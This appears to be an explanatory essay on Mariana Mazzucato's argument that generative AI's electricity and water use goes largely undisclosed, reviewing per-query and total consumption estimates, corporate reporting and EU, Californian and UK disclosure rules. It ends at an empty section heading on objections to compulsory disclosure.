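# Mariana Mazzucato on the energy and water costs of generative AI

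## Mazzucato's argument and the economics behind it

Mariana Mazzucato is an economist who studies where new technologies come from, who pays for them and who profits from them. She is a professor at University College London, where she founded and directs the Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose. She became widely known through *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), which credits the economic success of the United States to public investment in innovation more than to small government and free markets. Her author page on Project Syndicate, a commentary site, lists several later books, including *The Value of Everything*, *Mission Economy* and *The Big Con*, an attack on the consulting industry. She also co-chaired the Global Commission on the Economics of Water, which the Dutch government convened.

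Governments listen to Mazzucato's ideas. Bethany McLean, co-host of the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Capitalisn't*, noted in September 2026 that Mazzucato had advised Brazil, South Africa, Scotland and Barbados. Dugmore (2026) met her for a New Statesman profile, *Mariana Mazzucato, rockstar economist*, on a day when she was also due to see Britain's energy department.

In 2024 Mazzucato published an opinion article in the Guardian about the electricity and water that generative AI consumes. Generative AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, produce new text, pictures or code. She argued that they use large amounts of both resources and that companies leave much of this use undisclosed. She concluded that governments should require disclosure and steer AI towards green and public goals instead of leaving its direction to the companies that build it. This summary reconstructs her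 reasoning from her other writing and interviews, not from the text of the article.

### Data centres, training and inference

Most of the electricity and water used for generative AI goes to data centres, which are buildings full of computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Noone (2026), in *'It's truly staggering'*, says they look like giant, squat warehouses from outside. The servers draw electricity around the clock and give off so much heat that they need large cooling systems.

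Generative AI uses data centres for training and inference. In training, computers process an enormous body of text or images and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, so it happens each time somebody types a question. Both use water as well as electricity. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, separates the water that data centres use directly, mainly for cooling, from the water used to generate their electricity. A company can report the first and leave out the second, so a disclosure rule has to specify which it covers.

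### Who paid, who profits and who knows

Mazzucato's case for intervention starts with the public funding of technologies developed decades before AI data centres. She set it out most fully for AI in *Resisting digital feudalism*, an article for the February 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris (available in full from PubAffairs Bruxelles). She asks what Google would be without the internet, which the US defence research agency DARPA funded, and what Uber would be without GPS, which the US Navy funded. She makes the same point about Apple's touchscreens and its voice assistant, Siri. She argues that public agencies took the early risk on these technologies and private firms then built profitable products on them.

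Mazzucato then turns to rents, which in economics means income beyond what a firm needs to keep supplying its product. Rents usually come from control over something scarce. Since 2019 she has used the phrase "digital feudalism" for the way dominant platforms extract them. She argues that Facebook and Google control what billions of people see, and profit from that control by filling feeds with advertisements and "recommended" content. She and her colleagues at University College London call the resulting income algorithmic rents. The Omidyar Foundation supports her research on these rents, according to her website.

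She warns that AI companies could go the same way by charging for privacy, for freedom from advertising, or for a small business's basic listing in a search. They also depend on a bottleneck, because even a model that cost nothing to build would have to be powered and run through the cloud computing platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. She therefore sees the data centers that use the electricity and water as a source of market power too.

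Platforms conceal the algorithms that allocate users' attention, which protects their rents because outsiders have trouble telling whether a company is creating value or merely extracting it. Mazzucato concludes that governments should force platforms to disclose how they use their algorithms and should include this information in reporting standards, a task she compares with climate policy. She also lists what AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose, including the sources of their training data, the guardrails on their models and the harms their products cause.

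Electricity and water are not on that list. Mazzucato mentions AI's environmental impact one sentence later, as an added reason for urgency, but does not explain how it relates to the case for disclosure. Keeping a ranking algorithm secret protects a rent fairly directly, because it hides how the platform makes its money, but it is less obvious how keeping an electricity bill secret would do so. Secrecy might keep rivals from working out a company's costs, or keep a town from knowing what it is giving away when it offers land and water to a developer, but Mazzucato does not spell out either mechanism in the article.

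Economists of most schools would recognise a simpler reason for disclosure, which is that some of the harm falls on people outside the deal. If a data centre lowers the water table, it harms its neighbours whether or not the state funded GPS. A reader can therefore reject Mazzucato's history of Silicon Valley and still accept compulsory reporting of water use. The history matters more for her larger claim that the public is entitled to a say in what AI is for and a share in what it earns. One could object that the public already gets its return through taxes and useful products. Mazzucato answers in the same article that the companies often dodge their taxes and use their excess profits to hire talent away from the public institutions that made their success possible.

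### Shaping markets and attaching conditions

In the textbook view, markets generally work well but fail in particular ways, such as when a factory pollutes a river for free, and government's role is limited to correcting those failures with a tax, a subsidy or a rule. Mazzucato thinks this leaves government always reacting after the fact. She argues instead for market shaping, in which governments set the direction of markets as well as correct their failures. She told the journalist Fermín Koop in Dialogue Earth's *Mariana Mazzucato* (2026) that growth has a direction as well as a rate. On the Chicago Booth Review podcast, she said that the common good should be an objective, written into contracts between governments and companies from the beginning, so that governments no longer have to fix problems afterwards.

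Her main tool for doing this is conditionality, which means attaching obligations to public support. The support can be a grant, a loan or a subsidy, and it can also be a permit, a contract or access to public land. The report of the Global Commission on the Economics of Water, *The Economics of Water*, takes four dimensions of conditionality from a 2023 paper by Mazzucato and the economist Dani Rodrik:

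- the behaviour that the condition targets, such as affordable access to a product, or reinvestment of profits
- whether the condition is fixed or open to negotiation
- how the two sides share risks and rewards
- how the government measures and monitors performance

Suppose a town offers cheap land to a data centre developer. The targeted behaviour might be how much water the site draws in dry months. The town could set one limit for every developer or negotiate a limit for each site. It could also ask the company to spend part of its profits on restoring the local watershed, in return for the risk to the town's water supply. To check and enforce a limit, the town needs figures on the site's water use. That need links disclosure to conditionality more closely than the argument about rents does.

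The commission acknowledges that investment treaties protect foreign companies against state interference, so a government that takes back a water right may have to pay compensation. Some countries issue water permits that last 75 years. Conditions are therefore much easier to put into a new agreement than to add to an old one, and a government that waits until a data centre is running has given up most of its bargaining power.

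### Electricity and the DeepSeek example

Mazzucato has strong views on AI's environmental impact but offers rather little evidence about it in *Resisting digital feudalism*. She writes that the emissions of major AI companies have surged, and she cites a warning from the International Energy Agency that worldwide electricity consumption from data centres, AI and cryptocurrency could double by 2026. The warning is evidence of fast growth, but it covers more than generative AI. It includes cryptocurrency, and data centres also store files, stream video and run payrolls, so a doubling of the total would not show how much of the increase came from AI. She also presents the forecast as a consequence of the companies' rising emissions, although electricity use and emissions can diverge when the power supply gets cleaner or dirtier. Later measurements better separate AI from other uses, and electricity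 use from emissions.

Mazzucato then turns to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose model sent many US technology stocks down in January 2025. She sees it as a sign that AI could be developed differently, since DeepSeek appeared to have matched the performance of comparable models with much less computing power and energy. She wonders whether cheaper methods could also weaken the dominance of the large cloud companies, whose strength lies in owning so much computing capacity. She wrote that it was too early to tell whether the market would change, and concluded only that better software remains both feasible and necessary for reducing AI's environmental impact.

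That conclusion is sound within its limits, but total consumption also depends on the number of requests. If a new model needs half the electricity per request and people respond by sending three times as many, the electricity used for inference still rises by half. The article does not address the empirical question of whether use grows faster than efficiency.

DeepSeek is also a slightly awkward example for someone who wants public direction of technology. In her account, a company made the savings, and public conditions played no part. That is unsurprising, because AI companies pay for their electricity and so have a commercial reason to use less of it. That reason is weaker when a resource is cheap relative to the harm done by using it up, which is usually the case for water, according to the commission that Mazzucato co-chaired.

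### Water as a common good

Mazzucato co-chaired the commission with Tharman Shanmugaratnam, the president of Singapore; Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the head of the World Trade Organization; and the climate scientist Johan Rockström. The central proposal of their report is to govern the water cycle as a global common good, since rivers, aquifers and moisture in the air all cross borders. The report organises its recommendations around five "missions", and the fourth is to bring about "a clean-energy and AI-rich era with much lower water intensity". With this wording, the commission assumes that AI will grow, and it does not ask for less of it.

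The report argues that water is too cheap in most places, so people and companies waste it. It adds that low prices can draw water-intensive industries, such as data centres and coal-fired power plants, to the areas most at risk of water stress. Its remedies include charges for taking and polluting water, compulsory water audits for large users, minimum recycling standards for industrial processes, and higher efficiency standards for data centres and chip factories. Such charges are the textbook correction for a market failure, so in practice market shaping adds to the conventional tools rather than replacing them.

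The report covers data centres in about a paragraph of its chapter on the missions. Its examples are mostly measures companies took on their own, such as Google's use of seawater to cool a data centre in Hamina, Finland, and Meta's adjustments to humidity, temperature and airflow. These show that water-saving methods exist, but they are weaker support for the commission's claim that tighter standards would spread such methods and prompt new ones, because none of the examples includes a standard.

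The report is firmer on disclosure. It calls on business coalitions and civil society groups to push companies to publish their water footprints, and on regulators to speed up work on standards that would make publication compulsory, using lessons from the longer history of carbon reporting. Companies would have to report both how much they depend on water and how their operations affect it. The proposal covers companies in general, including data centre operators. Of all the texts connected with Mazzucato, this report comes closest to the op-ed's demand for transparency about resource use.

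Mazzucato's later article on water, *The World Needs a New Economics of Water* (2025), leaves out AI. She wrote it in August 2025 for a water investment summit in Cape Town. She argued that governments spend more than $700 billion a year on water and agriculture subsidies that often encourage overuse and pollution, and that they should redirect the money with clear conditions attached. Public development banks could make long-term loans for water infrastructure and in return require their private partners to reinvest profits in protecting watersheds. Digital infrastructure appears once, in a list of sectors that should work towards shared goals. The same reasoning would easily apply to a tax break for a data centre, but she does not make that application.

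### The 2026 book and the problem of capture

Mazzucato's latest book, *The Common Good Economy* (2026), offers what she calls a compass for economic policy, with five elements: purpose, participation, shared knowledge, shared rewards, and transparency. The publisher mentions water governance among the book's examples (Penguin, 2026). In discussion of the book, AI comes up mainly as a question of who gets paid. The Tablet's review, *How to propel the world towards a sustainable future*, observes that billions of users supply AI with their data and receive none of the financial reward.

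Her plainest recent statement on resource use came in the August 2026 Dialogue Earth interview, when Koop asked whether AI as currently financed and governed was compatible with the green transition. She replied that AI is neither good nor bad in itself and need not compete with the transition, provided that governments design the two to support each other. She did not want data centres "depleting essential water supplies" for uses of AI that nobody had steered towards the common good, which she called "the worst of both worlds". She gave no figures, but her answer shows that she judges water use partly by its purpose, so the same litre might be acceptable for one application and wasteful for another. Applying that test would require somebody to know what the computing was for and decide which purposes deserve the water, in addition to knowing total consumption.

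Nobody appears to have published a substantial reply that names the 2024 op-ed, but Mazzucato's wider programme has met a serious objection from Luigi Zingales, McLean's co-host on the Chicago Booth Review podcast. Zingales said that every lobbyist in Washington has a story about how the client serves the common good, and that companies keep capturing the government she wants to put in charge of redesigning markets. He was discussing the 2026 book, not AI's electricity or water use. The objection still applies to conditions on data centres, probably with most force where officials negotiate them one deal at a time, since each negotiation gives a company another chance to weaken them. Companies would have fewer such chances under a single reporting rule for everyone, although they could still lobby over what has to be counted.

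In *Resisting digital feudalism*, Mazzucato wrote that governments have already lost much of their expertise to higher private-sector salaries and decades of outsourcing to consultants. She asked what will happen when five private companies hold most of the technical knowledge. She concluded that governments should act now, while the technology and the ways of making money from it are still taking shape.

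## How much electricity and water generative AI uses

Mazzucato's claim that generative AI uses a great deal of electricity and water is hard to judge without first deciding what to count. A figure may cover one request or a whole industry, and AI alone or all data centres. Water figures may count water that evaporates or water that a power station takes from a river and returns. Much of the public argument comes from comparing different kinds of figures.

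### From electricity to evaporated water

A server turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat. Air or a circulating liquid carries that heat away from the chips without consuming water. Many operators then use cooling towers to remove the heat from the building. Warm water runs through the tower, and some of it evaporates, taking heat with it. The rest flows back to collect more heat. Evaporation leaves salt and minerals behind, so the operator has to discharge the remaining water after three to ten rounds and add fresh water, often of drinking quality.

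Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, distinguish two measures of water use. Water withdrawal is all the water an operator takes from a source. Water consumption is the part that does not return, mostly because it evaporates. In a cooling tower supplied with good-quality water, about 80% of the withdrawal evaporates.

Some data centres use outside air for cooling and need water only in very hot or very dry weather. Others have dry coolers, which use no water on site but generally need more electricity.

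Generating electricity takes water too. Plants that run on steam need water for cooling, and the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams lose water to evaporation. According to Li and colleagues, American power plants withdraw an average of about 43.8 litres for each kilowatt-hour they generate (enough to run a 1,000-watt microwave for an hour) but consume only about 3.1. A reported figure for withdrawal can therefore be fourteen times as large as one for consumption, for the same electricity.

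The researchers combine on-site and off-site water in one formula:

operational water = server energy × (on-site WUE + PUE × off-site litres per kWh)

WUE, or water usage effectiveness, is the number of litres a data centre consumes on site for each kilowatt-hour its servers use. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A data centre with a PUE of 1.17 uses an extra 0.17 kilowatt-hours, mainly for cooling, for each kilowatt-hour of computing. Lower is better for both measures. The formula multiplies only the off-site term by PUE because power plants supply the whole building, whereas WUE is already a rate per kilowatt-hour of server energy. The formula leaves out the water that factories use to make the chips, for which there is little public data.

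### The GPT-3 estimate

Li and colleagues applied the formula to GPT-3, the OpenAI language model whose later versions powered the first ChatGPT. They took 1,287,000 kilowatt-hours as the energy for training and used Microsoft's average figures for its American data centres. The formula gives about 708,000 litres on site (1,287,000 × 0.55) and about 4.73 million litres off site (1,287,000 × 1.17 × 3.142), for a total of about 5.44 million litres. Power plants account for 87% of the total.

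The same training run in other places would have given very different results:

| Location | PUE | On-site WUE (L/kWh) | Off-site water (L/kWh) | On-site total (million L) | Overall total (million L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US average | 1.17 | 0.55 | 3.142 | 0.71 | 5.44 |
| Arizona | 1.18 | 1.63 | 4.959 | 2.10 | 9.63 |
| Iowa | 1.16 | 0.14 | 3.104 | 0.18 | 4.81 |
| Texas | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.287 | 0.32 | 2.44 |
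| Washington | 1.15 | 0.95 | 9.501 | 1.22 | 15.29 |
| India (projected) | 1.43 | 0 | 3.445 | 0 | 6.34 |

Arizona's on-site water figure is almost twelve times Iowa's, although its total is only twice as large. The planned Indian site would use no cooling water, but its total would still exceed the American average because the building would be less efficient and need more electricity, which takes water to generate. Washington has the highest total in the table because it gets much of its electricity from dams, and the method counts evaporation from their reservoirs. It is debatable whether that water should be attributed to a data centre, since it would evaporate regardless of who bought the power.

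Nobody outside the companies knew which row was right, because OpenAI and Microsoft had not disclosed the training site. The energy figure was also an estimate by other researchers, and training energy varies considerably between models of the same size. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, list a published estimate of 433,000 kilowatt-hours for BLOOM, a model almost exactly as large as GPT-3 but trained on newer chips. With that input, the same formula would give about a third of the water.

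The GPT-3 case is mainly useful as history and as a demonstration of method, because current models are far larger and a single training run is a poor guide to the resources needed to develop one. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for the research group Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) writes that the final training run of xAI's Grok 4 took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. He adds that companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run.

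### What one request uses now

Li and colleagues also estimated how much water a single request uses. They started from an official estimate that GPT-3 needed about 0.4 kilowatt-hours to write 100 pages, and assumed 4 watt-hours for a medium-length exchange. At the average American rate of water use, such an exchange consumes 16.9 millilitres, of which 2.2 evaporate at the data centre. Their well-known comparison, a half-litre bottle of water for every 10 to 50 responses, comes from this calculation.

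The main company figures date from 2025 and are much lower. Google estimated that August that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. Microsoft researchers calculated a median of 0.34 watt-hours for very large models, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, an April 2026 report by the International Energy Agency.

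Google's energy figure is about a seventeenth of the one Li and colleagues assumed. Its water figure is a sixty-fifth of theirs, but it covers only cooling water. Generating 0.24 watt-hours of electricity at 3.142 litres per kilowatt-hour would consume roughly another 0.75 millilitres, bringing the total to about one millilitre. That total is also about a seventeenth of Li and colleagues' figure, and at that rate the half-litre bottle would last for about 500 prompts. The researchers' assumptions about water per kilowatt-hour therefore remain reasonable, and the two estimates differ almost entirely because of their energy figures.

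The estimate of 4 watt-hours may well have been reasonable at the time. Google reported cutting the energy per prompt 33-fold in the twelve months to May 2025, which implies a median of nearly 8 watt-hours a year earlier. Estimates can go out of date quickly at that rate, and anyone who applies the bottle comparison to an ordinary text chat today is probably wrong by a factor of ten or more.

The company figures also have gaps. A median describes the typical prompt but does not show how much the heaviest prompts use, although total consumption depends on them. Google's number covers only text, while generating video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text reply. The United Nations University's *AI's Environmental Cost, Made Visible* lists Altman's estimate of about a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water per query and notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the method.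 It also lists the French company Mistral's figure of 0.05 litres of water for a page of text, which is about 190 times Google's figure for a prompt. The length of the answer cannot explain so wide a gap, so the two companies are almost certainly counting different things.

### Totals for data centres and for AI

Estimates of total electricity use, given in terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours), differ even for past years. The research firm Gartner (2025) estimated that all the world's data centres used 448 TWh in 2025. Gartner (2026) barely changed that figure but raised its forecast for 2030. The IEA's figure is higher for 2025 and lower for 2030.

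| Estimate | What it counts | 2025 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, November 2025 | All data centres | 448 | 980 |
| Gartner, June 2026 | All data centres | 447 | Over 1,200 |
| IEA, April 2026 | All data centres | 485 | 945 |
| Gartner, November 2025 | AI servers only, without cooling | 93 | 432 |
| IEA, April 2026 | AI-focused data centres, with cooling | About 150 (implied) | About 465 |

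AI accounted for between a fifth and a third of data centre electricity in 2025, depending on whether the estimate includes cooling. Its share is rising fast. Gartner expects AI servers to use 175 TWh in 2026, 84% more than in 2025, while conventional servers' electricity use barely grows. None of these estimates covers generative AI alone, because the same specialised chips also run other kinds of AI.

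Mazzucato's discussion of DeepSeek left open whether AI use would grow faster than efficiency. So far it has. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. Major providers reported three times as many active users, many of whom had moved on to more energy-intensive tasks.

The share is larger in the United States, where Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. They expect 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. The IEA's US figure for 2024 is close, at 183 TWh, but its projection for 2030 is lower, at 426 TWh.

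A gap that wide is striking because the IEA uses a method that Smith's laboratory, Lawrence Berkeley, developed. Both groups count the servers that manufacturers ship, estimate how much power each one draws and how hard it works, and multiply by PUE. They rely on estimates because they cannot add up meter readings from the operators, and small changes in the assumptions have large effects. When Smith and colleagues raised the assumed idle power and utilisation of inference servers, both from 20% to 30%, their estimate for 2030 went up by 133 TWh, more than all of China's data centres used in 2025 by the IEA's count. The companies that run those servers could supply the real values. The 133 TWh difference is better evidence for Mazzucato's argument about disclosure than any of the totals, because it shows how much the estimate depends on values that outsiders do not know.

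Estimates of AI's total water use are even rougher, because they multiply two uncertain figures, AI's electricity use and the water used per unit of electricity. Li and colleagues projected that AI worldwide would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027. The upper end of that range is more than half of what the United Kingdom withdraws in a year. Nearly all of the water withdrawn for AI would be used to cool power plants, and most of it would return to its source. They projected that AI would consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres.

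The electricity estimate in that projection now looks too low. Li and colleagues assumed that AI servers would use 85 to 134 TWh in 2027, but Gartner now forecasts 258 TWh. If water use per kilowatt-hour stayed the same, water consumption would be about 1.15 billion cubic metres. That figure is more an illustration of scale than a forecast, because newer cooling systems and cleaner power could well reduce it.

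### One person's use and everybody's

The blogger Andy Masley and others argue that one person's chatbot use takes a negligible amount of energy, and the figures support them. They are responding to claims, such as the one that a ChatGPT request takes ten times as much energy as a web search, that have made some people uneasy about using chatbots at all. Ostrovsky puts a message to a free chatbot at about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. An average American household would have to send more than 400 messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, equates ten simple questions with about ten seconds of microwaving. She still thinks technology companies should be more open about their energy use.

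The objection is weaker for people who use AI agents, which work through long tasks by calling a model repeatedly. In January 2026 the software developer Simon Willison published an estimate for one heavy user of Claude Code, a programming agent, whose daily use equaled about 4,400 typical queries. At Ritchie's 0.3 watt-hours per query, that comes to 1.3 kilowatt-hours a day, or between 4% and 5% of an average American household's electricity. A dishwasher uses about as much in one run, so even this user has little reason for guilt, but it is far more than a few questions a day would use.

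Text chat uses little electricity even in total, although the usual reply to Masley is that small amounts add up. The IEA estimated that 10 billion queries a day, about four times what ChatGPT reported in mid-2025, would use roughly 3.6 TWh a year, assuming a generous 1 watt-hour per query. That is less than 1% of the electricity data centres use and about 4% of what Gartner attributes to AI servers alone.

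Most of the electricity must therefore go to something else. The IEA suggests it goes to training, images and video, agents, and business uses that do not appear in public figures. Bahi and colleagues, who reviewed published estimates but took no measurements, think agents can use ten to several thousand times as much energy as a single reply. The IEA notes that none of the companies with a published figure per query has said how it will divide its planned capacity among these uses.

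Masley's objection barely affects Mazzucato's claim, because she was writing about companies' total consumption and what they don't disclose. It would count against her if she had asked people to stop using chatbots. It does weaken the popular argument based on how much electricity and water a single prompt uses, and it shows that publishing that figure would provide only a little of the transparency she wants. Growth in total consumption is directly relevant to her claim, and for electricity it supports her, though AI still uses only a few percent of American power. Air conditioning uses 12%, by Ostrovsky's figures.

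### Local water stress

Mazzucato's claim about water depends more on where a data centre is than on any global total. Servers drawing a steady 100 megawatts use 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. A site with that load would evaporate about 3.9 million litres of water a day at Microsoft's average rate for Arizona, and about 340,000 litres at its average rate for Iowa. These rates are yearly averages, and cooling towers evaporate more water in hot weather, when a town's supply is likely to be under most strain.

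The IEA found that data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, but 20% to 30% of the electricity in some of the regions where they cluster. Their demand for cooling water is concentrated in the same places, and much of that water comes from the public supply. Li and colleagues note that Google's own data centres consumed more than 23 billion litres of water in 2023, nearly 80% of it drinkable.

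Operators can use dry coolers to save local water, but this moves part of the demand to power plants, which may be in a wetter or drier place. Running heavy computing at midday makes the most of solar power and so reduces emissions, but the heat also increases evaporation. Li and colleagues found that the carbon and water intensity of Virginia's electricity were almost uncorrelated over five days in April 2022, so a company that minimises one will not automatically reduce the other.

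There is less evidence of harm from water use than from electricity use. Li and colleagues modelled water consumption from company averages and did not measure whether any town was short of water. Ostrovsky's account of local damage concerns electricity prices and air pollution, including a rise in nitrogen dioxide near xAI's gas turbines in Memphis. To find out whether a data centre is straining a river or aquifer, residents would need to know how much water it withdraws and consumes each month, and how much the source can spare.

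## What companies disclose and what the law requires

Mazzucato's claim that AI's resource use is largely undisclosed holds up well for individual AI models and data centres, but less well for the biggest technology companies as a whole, since Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all publish environmental reports. Their company-wide totals don't show how much electricity went to AI or how much water came from a given town.

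### Figures for individual models

The longest record of what AI developers disclose comes from Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*. They took 754 models released between 2010 and early 2025 from Epoch AI's list of notable models and sorted them into three groups:

- direct disclosure, if the developer reported energy use or greenhouse gas emissions, whether measured or estimated
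- indirect disclosure, if the developer released enough for outsiders to make an estimate, such as the amount of computing used in training
- no disclosure, if outsiders had nothing to work with

No developer disclosed directly before 2019. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models, and fell once companies began to treat their models as commercial products. By the first quarter of 2025, most new notable models again had no disclosure.

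The researchers also examined usage, using traffic data published by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Of its 20 most popular models in May 2025, one (Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) had direct disclosure and three had indirect disclosure. Measured by the amount of text processed, 84% of usage went to models with no disclosure, 14% to models with indirect disclosure and 2% to the Llama model. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers. The share of usage with no disclosure would probably be higher among the general public, since so many people use ChatGPT. The test was also lenient, because a rough carbon estimate counted as direct disclosure and developers did not have to report water use to qualify.

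Researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023, scoring developers on 100 questions about what they make public. Three of the questions cover the energy use, carbon emissions and water use of a model's final training run. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies and found that the average score had dropped from 58 to about 40 in a year. Some of that drop may be because the researchers rewrote many questions and added new companies.

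Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon or water used to build their models. The ten include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Google and Mistral have published figures for the use of their models, but these questions are about building them.

In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, put the energy used for its model at 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours and the emissions at 2 to 300 tonnes. In 2025 it disclosed neither figure but still ranked among the top three companies overall.

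### The "ten times a Google search" figure

When companies publish no data, other people's guesses take its place. Luccioni and colleagues traced the best-known case, the claim that a ChatGPT request uses about 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search.

In 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. He was comparing financial costs, not energy use, and he had no connection with OpenAI. That October the researcher Alex de Vries multiplied Hennessy's ratio by 0.3 watt-hours per search, a figure from a 2009 Google blog post, and published an estimate of about 3 watt-hours per exchange.

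Luccioni and colleagues then examined 100 articles that Google News returned in April 2025 for "ChatGPT energy consumption". Fifty-three repeated the 3 watt-hour figure or the "ten times" comparison, and 22 gave a different precise figure. Only five cautioned readers or said that the true number was unknown.

The figure was probably about ten times too high by 2025, judging by the numbers OpenAI and Google released that summer. Energy per prompt has fallen steeply, so the figure may well not have been too high in 2023, but nobody outside the companies could have known either way.

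Some errors arise even when the relevant information is public. In 2019 Emma Strubell, a co-author of the Luccioni paper, estimated that an automated search for the best model design, an unusually energy-intensive procedure, could emit as much carbon dioxide as five cars in their lifetimes. Her 2019 paper gave only about 12 kilograms for a small training job. Journalists reported the five-car figure as the emissions from training AI models in general. That figure is now too low for many large models. Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, about 40 times as much.

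### Company reports

Companies are more open about their total use, but they report it unevenly. De Vries, who now publishes as Alex de Vries-Gao, compared the four largest companies for Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026). He ranked Meta first for transparency, Google and Microsoft about level, and Amazon last. Amazon reports the best water efficiency of the four but does not publish its electricity use. Google publishes no company-wide figure for water efficiency, arguing that a global average would obscure how it manages water risk in each place. De Vries-Gao estimates that Google would rank last on water efficiency.

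Only Meta reports the water used to generate its electricity. De Vries-Gao calculated from Meta's 2025 disclosures that this was about 24 times the water its data centres used directly. The ratio in the GPT-3 estimate was about seven. If the other companies' ratios fall anywhere in that range, their published water figures leave out most of the water. Peter Gleick, co-founder of the Pacific Institute, a water research group, told Axios that it was probably not fair to hold technology companies responsible for this water, but he thought the question was legitimate. He expected that counting the water would speed up the move to renewable power that needs little of it.

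The companies best known for AI publish less than any of these four. In August 2026, Raimonde and Maxwell (2026) reported in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed no greenhouse gas emissions and published no sustainability reports. Both rent computing from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Much of the electricity that ChatGPT and Claude use is therefore counted in other companies' totals, and outsiders cannot separate it.

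### What the law requires

Several laws now require some reporting, but none gives the public the total electricity and water use of a particular data centre or AI model.

| Rule | Applies to | Energy | Water | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Each data centre of at least 500 kW | Yes | Yes | National and EU-wide figures |
| EU rating scheme (first labels due in 2027) | Each data centre of at least 500 kW | Efficiency grade | Efficiency grade | A label for each site |
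| EU AI Act | Each general-purpose AI model | Yes | No | No energy figure |
| California's SB 253 | Companies with revenue above $1 billion | Emissions only | No | Company totals |
| UK energy and carbon reporting rules | Large companies | Yes | No | Company totals |

The Energy Efficiency Directive requires the most reporting. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the detailed rules, which cover any data centre whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts, a two-hundredth of the 100-megawatt load in the earlier example. Each year operators must report every site's energy use, water use, waste heat and use of renewable energy to a European database. The figures are totals for the calendar year, so even an official with full access could not see how much water a site used during a dry August.

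The public sees only totals for each country and for the EU. Article 5 of the regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep all information on individual sites confidential, because it affects operators' commercial interests. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traces that wording to industry proposals. In its December 2023 draft, the Commission said only that the data should appear in aggregated form. Early in 2024, Microsoft and the lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed the same additional article, and the Commission adopted it almost word for word. The Commission responded that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal.

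Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause might break EU transparency rules. They were particularly concerned about the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argued that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. That seems the better reading of the directive, which requires operators to publish information about their data centres, except for trade secrets. If the exception covers every figure from every site, operators have to publish very little.

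People close to the Commission defended the clause to Schmidt and Joyner by saying that operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. But by April 2026 the database had figures from only about 770 sites, or 36% of those that should have reported, and the Commission considered only 80% of the data reliable. Even fewer sites might have reported without the promise of secrecy, but the promise was not enough to get most of them to report.

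The rating scheme will make some information about each site public. The Commission put it forward on 21 September 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to scrutinise it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Under the July draft, described by the law firm Linklaters in *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), each label would carry two grades from A to G, one for PUE and one for WUE. A site would need a WUE of 0.10 litres per kilowatt-hour or less for an A, and anything above 1.00 would get a G. Microsoft's Arizona average of 1.63 would fall in the G band.

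These grades measure efficiency, so they are a poor guide to the strain on a local river. Servers drawing a steady 100 megawatts could take in 240,000 litres of water a day and still get an A, while a 1-megawatt site that took in 25,000 litres a day would get a G. The draft formula also leaves out water used at power plants. Schmidt and Joyner expected most of what operators report to stay confidential even after the labels appear.

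Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release a new general-purpose model in the EU to record its known or estimated energy consumption in their technical documentation. They must show this to the EU's AI Office or national regulators on request but need not publish it, so researchers and customers may still be unable to obtain the energy figures that Luccioni and colleagues were looking for. The Act does not require companies to record water use, and it exempts many free, open-source models from the energy requirement.

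American disclosure rules are about emissions. California's SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to report the greenhouse gases from their operations and the energy they buy, starting in November 2026. Raimonde and Maxwell point out that OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to postpone most of this reporting by classifying rented data centres as part of their supply chain, which the law is not expected to cover until 2027. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission has moved to scrap its own climate disclosure rules.

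In Britain, the Streamlined Energy and Carbon Reporting rules of 2019 require large companies to publish their energy use and emissions, but not their water use or a breakdown by site.

### Objections to compulsory disclosure

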